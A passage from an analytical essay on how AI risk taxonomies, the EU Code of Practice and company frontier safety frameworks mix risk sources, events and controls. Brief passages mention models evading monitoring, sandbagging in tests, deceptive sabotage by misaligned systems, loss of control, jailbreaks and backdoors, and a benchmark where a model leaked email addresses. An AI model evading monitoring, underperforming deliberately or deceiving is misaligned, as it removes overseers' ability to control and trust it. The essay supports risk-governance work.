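| Bengio and colleagues | Part of risk management | An obstacle to risk management | Malicious use |
| Shah and colleagues | A cause of structural risks; security is a mitigation | A governance problem, outside the paper's scope | Misuse, and possibly structural risks |

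Chin, who reviews many such lists, finds their coverage and categories "fairly subjective". That is a fair description of the headings, but the lists also differ because each group had a different aim. Bengio and colleagues were summarising evidence and do not make policy recommendations, whereas Shah and colleagues were planning one company's technical work. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the public and governments to act on competition and safety culture, and giving a subject its own heading makes it hard to overlook. Banks gave cyber risk its own category for much the same reason.

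Chin proposes instead writing out a pathway for each risk, starting with a hazard, an event and a consequence. For an attack with biological or chemical weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of the agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The criminals' virus fits this pathway. The developer's hurry and poor security are not hazards, events or consequences in this sense, but Chin also records other risk sources that contribute to a scenario, and both could be listed among those.

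## The EU Code of Practice and company safety frameworks

The European Union has an official list of contributing sources like those Chin records. It is in an appendix to the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025). The chapter deals with systemic risks, which in the EU's sense are risks of large-scale harm, from the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

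The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that have not signed the Code must show in another way that they meet these duties. Companies that have signed must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, and a report on each new model that explains why its risks are acceptable. A company that overlooks one of the Code's risks may therefore have to explain the omission to a regulator.

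### Types, nature, sources and specified risks

The appendix has four parts, which describe risks in different ways.

| Part of the appendix | Categories | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Types of risks" | "Risks to public health", "Risks to safety" and "Risks to public security", plus two wider types, "Risks to fundamental rights" and "Risks to society as a whole" | Consequences, sorted by what could suffer |
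| "Nature of systemic risks" | "Essential characteristics" (3 entries) and "Contributing characteristics" (6 entries) | Descriptions of a risk, such as how fast it develops or whether anyone can reverse it |
| "Sources of systemic risks" | "Model capabilities" (14 entries), "Model propensities" (10) and "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources" (13) | Risk sources |
| "Specified systemic risks" | "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear"; "Loss of control"; "Cyber offence"; "Harmful manipulation" | Mostly events |

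Capabilities are what a model can do, and propensities are what it tends to do. Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as running other software or controlling machinery.

A company that follows the Code starts from the five types, lists the risks its model might pose, and narrows the list by looking at the nature and sources of each. It must also assess the four specified risks, whatever else it finds. It then writes scenarios for every remaining risk and estimates the probability and severity of harm. These steps cover the three questions that Kaplan and Garrick thought a risk analysis should answer.

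Some entries differ in kind from their neighbours. The examples for the five types include major accidents, which are events, and concentration of power, which could be a result of AI or a cause of later harm. Among the specified risks, "Loss of control" is clearly an event, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. "Cyber offence" covers large attacks that a model makes possible, but its definition also includes lower barriers for attackers, which are a source, like the "eased access" in NIST's list. "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" is a string of adjectives, and the attacks and accidents appear only in its definition.

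### Controls in the list of sources

Several of the 37 sources concern precautions or desirable properties. At least six have a counterpart among the Code's mitigations.

| Entry in the source list | Kind | Counterpart among the mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| "level of human oversight" | Control | Monitoring of what goes into and comes out of the model |
| "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" | Weak control | Safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them |
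| "vulnerability to model exfiltration" | Weak control | Encryption and limits on who can copy the model |
| "lack of appropriate infrastructure security" | Missing control | Cybersecurity for the company's network and buildings |
| "release and distribution strategies" | A choice that can act as a control | Gradual release, starting with vetted users |
| "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" | Missing system property | Techniques that let people follow a model's written reasoning |

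Calling these items "sources" is mostly correct under ISO's definition, which the Code's glossary follows closely, because a source can give rise to risk in combination with other things. Poor security cannot create a biological weapon by itself, but it can lead to one if a determined thief steals a capable model.

The entry on human oversight should specify a low level of oversight, since strong oversight reduces risk. The two entries that begin with "vulnerability" fit ISO's term "vulnerability" more closely than its term "risk source". Under that narrower reading, the thief is the risk source and the model's lack of protection is the vulnerability. But ISO's definition of a risk source is broad enough to include both, so the Code's usage is not wrong.

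Mixing risk sources with controls can lead assessors to count the same precaution twice. A company's report on a model must compare the risk when mitigations are in place with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. If assessors rate the risk sources lower because oversight is strong, and then also credit that oversight as a mitigation, they reduce the estimate twice for one precaution. The rule on safety margins has a similar overlap. It requires companies to allow separately for uncertainty about risk sources and for the chance that someone circumvents the mitigations, but the removal of guardrails belongs under both.

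### Organisational functions as commitments

The Code covers organisational functions in a commitment on responsibility, separate from its appendix on risks. Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient. The last column applies these responsibilities to the developer in the earlier example, which postponed security work to beat a rival and had its model stolen by criminals.

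| Responsibility | Who holds it | What they might have done |
|---|---|---|
| "Systemic risk oversight" | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent body | Asked whether security was keeping up with the model's abilities |
| "Systemic risk ownership" | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research | Delayed the release or paid for the security work |
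| "Systemic risk support and monitoring" | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Assessed the risk of theft and reported the postponement |
| "Systemic risk assurance" | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit team and outside auditors where appropriate | Checked whether the promised security existed |

The head of research has a reason to release the model quickly, so somebody else has to monitor the risk. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as assigning oversight to one board member.

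Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote "a healthy risk culture". Its examples of evidence of such a culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. Hendrycks and colleagues treat weak safety culture as part of a category of catastrophic risk, while under the Code it is a failure to meet a commitment.

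Like NIST's Govern function, this arrangement keeps organisational functions out of the risk list by providing a separate place to record when they are missing. A company without a risk committee can record the gap under Measure 8.1, and its yearly review of its own framework should find it. If the gap makes a particular safeguard less reliable, it also affects the risk estimate for a scenario already on the list.

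The Code distinguishes less clearly between functions and controls. Its glossary classes the commitments on responsibility, reporting and documentation as "governance mitigations", alongside safety and security mitigations. An audit committee and an output filter therefore both count as mitigations, although they fall under separate commitments.

The 37 sources do not include competition between developers. The reference to incentives in Measure 8.3 is probably the closest the Code comes, but it would apply only to a developer's hurry, not to the rivalry that causes it. The omission is understandable in a document about what one company can do, but competition is a common driver of the other failures.

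The rules on serious incidents separate the stages of an accident more fully. A company must report the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, and a root cause analysis that includes any failed safeguards. The developer would have five days to report the theft after learning that its model was involved, and ten days to report a death. It could give the root cause in a later report, just as banks record a loss first and its root cause later.

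### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google track

Many AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in which the research organisation METR compares twelve of these frameworks, lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements. These thresholds are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards.

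The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets the Code and a Californian law on AI transparency. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation for managing its most serious risks.

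| Framework | Tracked categories | Kind | Safeguards | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production"; "Novel chemical/biological weapons production"; "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings"; "Automated R&D in key domains" | Capabilities, though the entry on misaligned systems also depends on how people use them | Two columns beside the thresholds | A section with eight measures |
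| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Capabilities | Responses to each threshold | An appendix |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "Cyber offense"; "Chemical, biological, radiological & nuclear (CBRN)"; "Harmful manipulation"; "Loss of control" | Mostly events, measured by capabilities | Separate passages on safety and security | A short section on responsibility |
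| Google | "CBRN"; "Cyber"; "Harmful Manipulation"; "ML R&D and Misalignment" | Capabilities, with some propensities in the last | Separate passages for misuse and for misalignment | One paragraph |

None of the four lists has a category for a missing control or an organisational function. A weak audit team might make any of the listed risks worse, but it would belong in the governance section.

The categories still differ in kind. Anthropic's entry on misaligned systems applies when people rely heavily on an AI system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system has enough autonomy and capacity for deception to carry out serious sabotage. The first two conditions describe how the system is used and the third describes the model itself, so Anthropic's term for its entries, "capability or usage" thresholds, is accurate. The list has no cyber category, but Anthropic says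 it will use separate documents where laws cover more than this policy does.

The entries on research and development (R&D) are harder to classify. Google says that a model's ability to speed up machine learning research could be a "cross-cutting risk factor" for misuse, misalignment and structural risks, which makes it a driver of risk as well as a capability. One of Google's thresholds requires that a model "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, so Google can confirm that a model has crossed it only after the acceleration has happened. Anthropic can also find that a model has crossed its R&D threshold by observing, or expecting, a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Anthropic revised this definition in July 2026 and admits that it has proved difficult to apply.

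Competition plays a larger role in Anthropic's policy than in the Code. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, because a careful developer that paused alone might leave less careful ones in the lead. It promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Competition therefore affects which safeguards Anthropic commits to, but it is not one of the risks Anthropic tracks.

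OpenAI's newer framework closely follows the Code's four specified risks. For three of them, it describes three tiers of model capability. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help to novices who want to create known threats. The tiers for loss of control include the ability to evade monitoring, so a model that could evade it but never tries would reach the same tier as one that does so whenever it can, even though this propensity affects the actual risk.

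OpenAI's published framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing before it. This is plausible because an influence campaign depends on its audience and on how many accounts spread it. But the Code requires capability tiers for all four of its specified risks, including this one, and allows other criteria only for other risks. The public document is a summary, so the full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain the missing tiers.

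"Critical" is the highest capability level in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to capabilities at this level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach it for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

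OpenAI knew from the category what to test for well before it had settled what to do about a positive result. That delay is a weakness in the plan, but keeping capabilities and safeguards separate also lets OpenAI strengthen its monitoring without changing what counts as a critical cyber capability.

### What capability lists leave out

Ziosi and colleagues found that many companies' frameworks focus mainly on capabilities and some propensities, such as deliberately underperforming in tests. These frameworks give less systematic attention to affordances and the setting in which people use a model. This can hide the effect of choices about access and about connections to other software.

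Suppose two companies have equally capable models for finding software flaws. One lets 50 vetted security engineers use its model on a closed network, and the other lets anyone download its model. Both models cross the same capability threshold, but the second is much more likely to contribute to an attack. In the Code's list of risk sources, the differences would fall under release strategy, number of users and the motivation of malicious actors.

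The best defence of capability thresholds is that they separate models that could cause severe harm from those that lack the capabilities to do so. Google identifies the main paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. If a model lacks those capabilities, releasing it carelessly should add little risk through that path. Companies can also test capabilities before release, when they have little evidence about users. For weapons and cyberattacks, this reasoning seems sound as long as the tests are good enough to find what a model can do.

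It is weaker for harms that depend on how many people use a model or how they use it. Ziosi and colleagues say performance tests may not reveal some risks, such as those to fundamental rights. A moderately capable model that thousands of employers use to reject job applicants could do more damage than a far more capable one with a dozen users. Google's framework treats a model below all its thresholds as posing an acceptable level of risk for release, so handling such a case would depend on the company's other policies.

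The criticism also concerns how companies decide what is acceptable. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit refers directly to an accident, whereas a capability threshold is only a proxy for one because it leaves out how many people want to cause harm, what else they would need and how well their targets can defend themselves.

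Ziosi and colleagues based their finding on the companies' 2025 frameworks, and the 2026 versions address part of it. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems includes access and reliance. Once a model reaches one of Google's thresholds, the company considers the scale of the release, past incidents and, for misalignment, the model's propensities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups safeguards by setting, with isolated environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. In most of these cases, though, the setting affects how the company responds to a risk, not whether it tracks the risk.

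The Code has helped preserve this emphasis on capabilities. Its list of risk sources gives almost as much space to affordances and context as to capabilities, but its rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable require tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". Companies may add propensities, risk estimates and other measures, but do not have to.

Adding context can also make an assessment less strict. Google considers whether other public models already have the same capability and weaker safeguards, in which case its own release may add little risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if every company makes this comparison with its rivals, the total risk can keep rising without any one release appearing to be responsible.

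## Two catalogues that label or separate their entries

The Code's list of 37 risk sources includes weak and missing controls without distinguishing them from the other entries. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) labelled every entry in their own catalogue, in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. They worked at the AI Standards Lab, a research group, and wrote for people drafting standards and codes of practice under the EU's AI Act. They put the entries in the public domain so that a drafting committee could copy them into a standard.

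### The AI Standards Lab's labels

Each entry has a title, a description and one of two labels, "risk source" or "risk management measure". Measures that researchers are still testing also carry the word "experimental". The descriptions explain what a source or measure is, but not when anyone should use a measure, because whoever writes the rules decides that separately.

Some headings cover stages in a model's life, such as development and deployment, and others cover subjects such as cybersecurity. Most list sources and measures together, as five neighbouring entries under the training heading show.

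| Entry | Label | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Risk source | Inputs designed to fool a model, such as a sticker that makes a self-driving car misread a stop sign |
| Adversarial training | Measure | Training the model to respond correctly to such inputs |
| Robust overfitting in adversarial training | Risk source | With further training, the model gets worse at resisting attacks in tests |
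| Robustness certificates | Experimental measure | Proof that a model will withstand attacks up to a certain size |
| Exploitation of robustness certificates | Risk source | An attacker who knows the certified limit designs attacks that fall just outside it |

This arrangement has a practical advantage over separate lists of risks and mitigations. An engineer who looks up adversarial training sees on the same page how it can go wrong. The labels also let readers pick out only the sources or only the measures.

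Gipiškis and colleagues say that their headings are a search aid, not a taxonomy. They accept that some headings overlap and that an entry could belong under several. Model testing, for example, can happen both before and after release.

### When a safeguard is also a source of risk

Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge two different situations. A measure can itself be a source of risk, and some of the risk sources they list are inadequacies in measures.

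Some measures create new dangers. A robustness certificate gives attackers information they would not otherwise have. Excessive safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Techniques for understanding a model's inner workings can help someone find and weaken the parts that keep it safe.

Other measures simply don't work. The entry "auditor failure" covers auditors who do not disclose the risks they find or who get too little cooperation from the company. An auditor who stays silent about a dangerous flaw did not create it, and the same poor audit of a safe model would have hurt nobody.

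Both situations carry the label "risk source", which ISO's broad definition allows, but someone estimating risk would have to treat them differently. A measure that creates a new danger adds a scenario to the analysis, whereas a failed audit makes existing scenarios more likely.

Weaknesses in measures also take up a lot of space. The heading on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, has ten risk sources, while the heading on weapons has two. Six of the ten concern ways a model can see test material in advance, such as by training on a translated copy of the questions. These are useful warnings for a test designer, but their number, like the number of actions in NIST's profile, is a poor guide to importance. The authors do not claim that all their risks matter equally.

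### What two labels leave out

Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue has no label for harms, so every entry that is not a measure has to be labelled a risk source. They define risk sources as coming before harms in the causal chain, yet they give this label to "damage to critical infrastructure" and "diminishing societal trust due to disinformation or manipulation", which are consequences. They also give it to competitive pressure on developers, which is a driver.

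The label "measure" is similarly broad. It covers setting aside enough staff and time for risk management, as well as risk matrices, which are grids for ranking risks by likelihood and severity. Both fit the paper's definition, which includes identifying risks as well as reducing them, but neither acts on a particular risk. A matrix helps managers decide which risks to treat, and that decision is part of the risk management function's work.

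The catalogue seems to mislabel "Release strategy disagreement between developers" as a measure, because the entry describes a danger. If several companies restrict access to their models and one releases an equally capable model without restrictions, criminals can use that one. The label is probably an editing slip, and a minor one in a catalogue of this length, but a committee that copied out all the measures would copy this one too.

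### The appendix on harms and sources

Gipiškis and colleagues criticise MIT's domain list for including causes among its effects. An appendix to their paper proposes an alternative with one taxonomy for harms and another for "dimensions" of risk sources.

The harms fall into two groups. Direct harms come from what an AI system produces or does, and include discrimination, fraud and infrastructure failures. Negative externalities are mostly side effects of building and running AI, such as the environmental damage from making hardware.

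Each dimension of a risk source is a question with a short list of answers, intended to be mutually exclusive and to cover every case. The table applies the five dimensions to the bank whose loan system learned from biased records.

| Dimension | Possible answers | Biased loan records |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, partially intentional | Unintentional |
| Entity | Human, AI, a combination | A combination, since people chose the records and the system scores the applicants |
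| Failure dynamics | Isolated failure, system failure | Isolated failure |
| Technical attributes | Capability, inadequacy | Inadequacy, due to biased training data |
| Stage at which the risk emerges | Before deployment, after deployment | Before deployment |

The resulting harm goes under "discrimination and bias" in the other taxonomy. Biased training data and discriminatory decisions, two entries from the bank's original list, therefore have separate places, so an analyst can record them as the source and harm of a single scenario.

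MIT's causal taxonomy has no equivalent of the failure dynamics dimension, which draws on Perrow's theory of normal accidents. In an isolated failure, the harm follows predictably from the underlying fault, as when biased records lead to biased decisions. A system failure causes harm through the way the parts interact. The paper's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, a brief stock market collapse caused partly by trading algorithms that were each working as intended. Testing the algorithms one at a time could not have revealed the problem.

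The taxonomy of harms is less consistent. It includes cyberattacks, which are events, and dangerous content such as weapons instructions, which is a source of harm. Under "operational harms" it lists financial markets, a place where harm can occur. Its direct harms come largely from two existing lists, one of which is NIST's twelve generative AI risks, and some of the mixing comes from those lists too.

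The dimensions can be ambiguous too. According to the paper, a system that produces falsehoods could be showing either a capability for fiction or an inadequacy in telling the truth. None of the dimensions covers a missing control, so the bank's "inadequate monitoring" still has no clear place.

### Whether completeness matters more than organisation

Gipiškis and colleagues conclude that there is no obviously best way to arrange risk sources, and that a complete list is more important than a well-organised one. This is persuasive because they designed the list mainly as a checklist for engineers who are assessing a model and do not want to overlook anything. A missing entry would be a more serious problem for these engineers than one under an odd heading, which they could still find.

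A labelled mixed list is also good enough for drafting a standard. The committee can use the labels to decide whether a passage belongs in the section on identifying risks or the section on treating them, and can choose its own headings.

The catalogue's labels are not enough for choosing measures, because no field connects a measure to the risk sources it addresses. All twelve entries under the heading on attacks are risk sources, including jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety training) and hidden backdoors, so a reader has to look for defences under other headings. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that provides such connections. A company describes how it plans to use AI, and the software estimates the risks and suggests mitigations linked to them.

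Like the tags in NIST's profile, the labels do not show whether a measure acts before or after an event. This can be hard to decide, as in the catalogue's example of a bow-tie diagram, where the event is an AI system giving someone information on how to make a biological weapon. The diagram puts customer identity checks on the right, among the controls that limit the damage. But a company can check customers before its system answers them, which could prevent the event, so the checks arguably belong on the left, among the preventive controls.

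The catalogue is least suitable for adding up risks, because a single campaign could fit three separate entries: disinformation at scale, personalised disinformation and AI in political influence campaigns.

Ranking completeness above organisation also has a drawback, because organisation helps people find out what is missing. When Google DeepMind's researchers crossed two principles of classification, they could see from the empty combinations where to look for overlooked accidents. A long list under loose headings has no empty combinations to check. Gipiškis and colleagues say that their catalogue is not exhaustive, so a stricter arrangement might have helped them with completeness, which they considered more important.

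### How Eticas separates a risk from its mechanisms

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, separates different kinds of thing within each entry of its taxonomy. It describes the taxonomy as a vocabulary for naming and locating risks, suitable for audit reports and submissions to regulators. Version 3.0.0, from July 2026, has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* criticises other taxonomies for mixing different kinds of entries in one list. In its example, discriminatory outcomes are a harm, dataset bias is a mechanism (a concrete way in which a harm surfaces) and lack of team diversity is a root cause. An auditor needs to tell them apart because the harm determines what to measure, the mechanism determines where to look for it, and the cause determines what to recommend.

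This is a good reason to separate them, but the paper's own sorting is uncertain. It calls dataset bias a mechanism and lists "unrepresentative training data" as an example of a cause, although the two can be the same thing. It also puts causes in the same category as remedies, such as a parity constraint, which requires a system to treat groups similarly. On a bow-tie diagram, unrepresentative data would be a cause on the left and the parity constraint would be a control on the line leading from it.

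Eticas addresses this by naming one abstract risk in each subcategory and listing its mechanisms in a separate field. For unequal outcomes between protected groups, the field lists four mechanisms: compounded disadvantage for people who belong to several such groups, barriers for disabled people, worse service for some groups, and uneven access to opportunities such as jobs and credit. These are closer to forms of the harm than to causes, but an auditor can use them to decide what to test.

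The benefit is clearer for leaks of personal data. A model can reveal something that a user typed into it (disclosure) or something it learned during training (memorisation). Eticas illustrates disclosure with published results from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The test put people's email addresses in the model's input and measured how often the model revealed them.

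| Examples of a disclosure shown to the model first | Email addresses revealed | Severity, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

Eticas grades a subcategory by its worst result, so this one gets an E, the lowest grade. An average would have hidden that the model stopped refusing once someone showed it an example.

The thresholds also depend on the mechanism. The highest severity starts at a rate of 60% for disclosure but 30% for memorisation, because a user who types in personal data has some awareness of the exposure, whereas perhaps nobody using the system knows what it memorised. A mechanism that has no test yet, such as data passing from one customer to another, appears as an empty slot in the entry. A list with only the word "privacy" would not show these differences.

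### One subcategory for each test

Eticas defines a subcategory as a risk that a single test protocol can assess. It splits any risk that would require two methods and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. The subcategories are therefore all divided on the same basis, unlike those in many lists of AI risks, and each is small enough for an audit team to plan how to test it.

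The rule leaves out risks that an audit cannot measure. Eticas compared its taxonomy with NIST's twelve risks and found that the taxonomy covered seven directly and four partially. It did not cover intellectual property, because an audit of a system cannot settle questions of copyright or patents. Eticas reports this gap and recommends another framework for it, which is more helpful than claiming a weak match.

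Eticas does not seem to apply the rule strictly. Disclosure and memorisation need different tests, data and thresholds, so a literal reading of the rule would make them two subcategories, but Eticas puts them in one. It presumably regards them as parts of one protocol, in which case the division into subcategories depends largely on how broadly an auditor defines "protocol".

More importantly, the rule does not distinguish between kinds of entry. An auditor can use one method to check whether a loan system refuses more women than men, and another to check whether the bank has made anyone responsible for it. Both would qualify as subcategories, although the first is a harm and the second is a missing organisational function.

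### Governance beside Bias and Fairness

The ten top-level categories contain several kinds of thing.

| Category | Kind | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and Fairness | Consequence | Unequal outcomes, treatment or representation |
| Privacy and Confidentiality | Mostly events | Leaks and improper use of data, with weak security as one example |
| Reliability | Missing system property | Incorrect or inconsistent outputs |
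| Governance | Missing controls and functions | Inadequate accountability, documentation and compliance processes |
| Security and Misuse | Mostly events | Attacks on AI systems and deliberate harmful use |
| Environmental Impact | Consequence | Emissions, waste and use of resources |
| Transparency and Explainability | Missing system property | Inadequate explanation of how a system works or reaches decisions |
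| Agentic AI | Type of system | Problems specific to systems that plan and act on their own |
| Autonomy and Agency | Interaction | People relying too much on AI or losing meaningful control |
| Organisational Readiness | Driver | Weak skills, leadership and management of change |

Some of these could go elsewhere, since an incorrect output, for instance, is strictly an event. The last two categories are still in development, and Eticas has not published their full contents.

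The clearest problem is Eticas's *Governance* category, which the May 2026 version of its page defines as the risk that a system "lacks adequate structures, policies, or accountability mechanisms". All three of its sub-groups describe something missing or inadequate, such as absent audit trails or unclear responsibilities. By Eticas's own distinction, these are causes, just as lack of team diversity is a cause in its example of a confused list.

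*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* defends its governance category by calling governance "the primary failure mode in real incidents". It argues that systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check them for fairness before release. The paper bases this claim on Eticas's experience of auditing more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors, but gives no figures and cites no study.

The claim is plausible and draws on a lot of experience, but the paper does not report how many of those audits found a missing process, or how often a missing process led to harm. In a passage about another company's framework, it makes only the weaker claim that "many real failures" originate in governance and process controls. Its benchmark tests covered privacy and bias but not governance. Eticas sells audits, and the paper discloses this interest.

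To show that a missing process mattered, Eticas would need to compare similar organisations with and without that process. Even a count of incidents would not be enough. If nine out of ten organisations had no fairness check, and the check made no difference, about nine out of ten discriminatory systems would still come from organisations without one.

If systems discriminate because a process was missing, as claimed, then the missing process is a cause of the harm. This is a good reason to make governance prominent in an audit, but it does not justify classifying Governance as another harm at the same level as Bias and Fairness.

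Listing both at the same level can also count one failure twice. If the bank's system refuses sound applicants from one district and nobody has checked it for fairness, the bank could get a poor grade in both categories.

A better defence would be that the categories are subjects for an audit. Checking a company's policies and records is different work from testing its model, so a separate heading helps a team to plan. This defence is harder to use because Eticas criticises ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's main framework on the grounds that they assess organisations instead of the behaviour of AI systems. Eticas presents its own findings as measured properties of the system, even though a missing policy is a fact about the organisation.

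### Matching harms to ISO controls

Eticas distinguishes kinds more carefully when it links its entries to other frameworks. It uses a standard from W3C, the web standards organisation, for connecting vocabularies with several strengths of match (Miles and Bechhofer, 2009, *SKOS Reference*). Eticas calls unequal outcomes for protected groups a "close match" for an ISO/IEC 42001 control that requires impact assessments. It avoids "exact match" because, it explains, a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing.

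The reasoning is sound, but "close match" still seems too strong. W3C introduced the term for concepts similar enough to be used interchangeably in some searches. A search for discrimination could usefully return the duty to assess it, but that makes the two related rather than similar. In a data file from May 2026, Eticas linked environmental impact to the same ISO control with the weaker label "related match", which would suit both cases better.

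Eticas has sometimes treated risks and controls as exact matches. Its July paper describes leaks of personal data as an exact match for "Prevent PII leakage", a control in a standard for AI agents. (PII is personally identifiable information.) The May data file made Governance an exact match for ISO's controls on policies and internal organisation, which equated the lack of adequate policies with the policies themselves. In the July paper, Eticas more cautiously calls these controls "the closest of the governance mappings".

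Eticas's criticism of other taxonomies therefore applies to its own top level, which lists causes (Governance and Organisational Readiness) beside harms such as discrimination. It applies much less to the entries Eticas has published in full. These separate each harm from the ways it surfaces, and an auditor could use them without adopting the ten top-level categories.

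## Why the mixing happens and what it costs

Even critics of mixed lists, such as Eticas, produce them, so carelessness probably does not fully explain the mixing. The table compares the main lists with the *FH AI Risk Taxonomy* (2022) from ForHumanity, a US charity that writes criteria for auditing AI systems.

| List | Purpose | What it lists | Kinds it mixes | Where controls and functions sit |
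|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel event types | Record losses and set capital | Loss events | Events, with a few missing controls | Outside the list, unless their failure causes a loss |
| ORX event list | Compare and manage operational risks | Events | Events, departments' work, safeguards, themes | Some headings name safeguards |
| NIST draft of 2021 | Agree on terms | "Risk sources" | System properties, principles, one control | Monitoring is among the principles |
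| NIST Generative AI Profile | Show organisations where to look | Risks that generative AI creates or worsens | Sources, events, consequences, a field of law | Separate actions, tagged with risks |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain list | Give users a common frame of reference | Entries from 74 documents | Sources, drivers, consequences, missing controls and properties | A separate list of mitigations |
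| Hendrycks and colleagues | Warn the public and suggest remedies | Sources of catastrophe | Misuse, a driver, weak organisations, system behaviour | Remedies in each chapter; their absence is a category |
| Bengio and colleagues | Summarise evidence for policymakers | Risks, by how the harm starts | Events and consequences | A separate chapter |
| EU Code of Practice | Help companies meet legal duties | Types, characteristics, sources and specified risks, listed separately | Weak and missing controls among the sources | Separate commitments |
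| Gipiškis and colleagues | Supply text for standards | Labelled sources and measures | Consequences, drivers and weak controls among the sources | Beside the sources, with their own label |
| *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* | Plan and grade audits | Risks that one test protocol can assess | Harms, events, missing functions, a driver | Their absence is a category |
| ForHumanity | Connect AI risks to controls and board reports | Areas of control | System properties, functions, values | They determine the categories |

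Covering controls separately helps, but it doesn't keep them out of the list of risks. The EU Code has a commitment on security but still lists poor security as a source of risk. MIT's researchers have a list of mitigations, but their list of risk domains still includes governance failure.

### Five possible explanations

A list compiled from other lists can inherit their mixture, as the ORX and MIT lists seem to have done. For example, the documents Slattery and colleagues collected include *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which sorts large-scale risks by who is responsible. Lists of controls can inherit a mixture too. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) bases its taxonomy of responses to AI incidents on MIT's list of mitigations and keeps all of the list's 23 subgroups, including the overloaded one called "risk management".

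But a taxonomy that draws on earlier ones doesn't have to copy their mixed categories. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, also drew on existing taxonomies and on more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues. They decided to list only harms and leave out causes and risks, so that the public could understand the result. Their nine types of harm include physical, psychological and financial harm. A few of the 69 subcategories, such as identity theft, are arguably events, but none of the nine types is a missing control.

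Some lists mix kinds because their authors turned ethical principles into risks. NIST's 2021 draft fits this explanation well. ForHumanity goes further and recommends that companies link their usual risk categories to principles, or replace them with principles, in board reports. It argues that headings such as "financial" and "reputational" describe damage to the organisation and leave out damage to people, society and the environment. That criticism is fair, but a board that learns only that "transparency" is a high risk still doesn't know what might happen. The Basel list doesn't fit this explanation, because it includes missing controls but didn't start from ethical principles.

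Authors may also draw categories so that a team can own or test them. The clearest case is ForHumanity, which built its 13 categories around "control capabilities", fairly independent sets of controls that an organisation needs to avoid bad outcomes. The categories are privacy, security, safety, bias, governance, ethics, transparency, explainability, accountability, accessibility, diversity, human agency and sustainability. A second level, called "activities/measures", mostly contains properties such as accuracy and resilience, and a third contains root causes such as poor data. ForHumanity lists the types of impact separately.

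Giving diversity and accessibility their own categories makes it more likely that somebody will be responsible for them. ForHumanity points out that earlier risk models often had no controls for either. But this arrangement also puts bias, which can harm people directly, at the same level as governance, which is work that people do.

Testing does not have to produce a mixture, though. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, refined the categories of its safety benchmark by writing and reviewing test prompts, but *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) defines every category as a group of hazards. This may be because a benchmark tests only what a model does. Eticas's auditors also examine a company's policies and records, so the categories that suit their work will be of different kinds.

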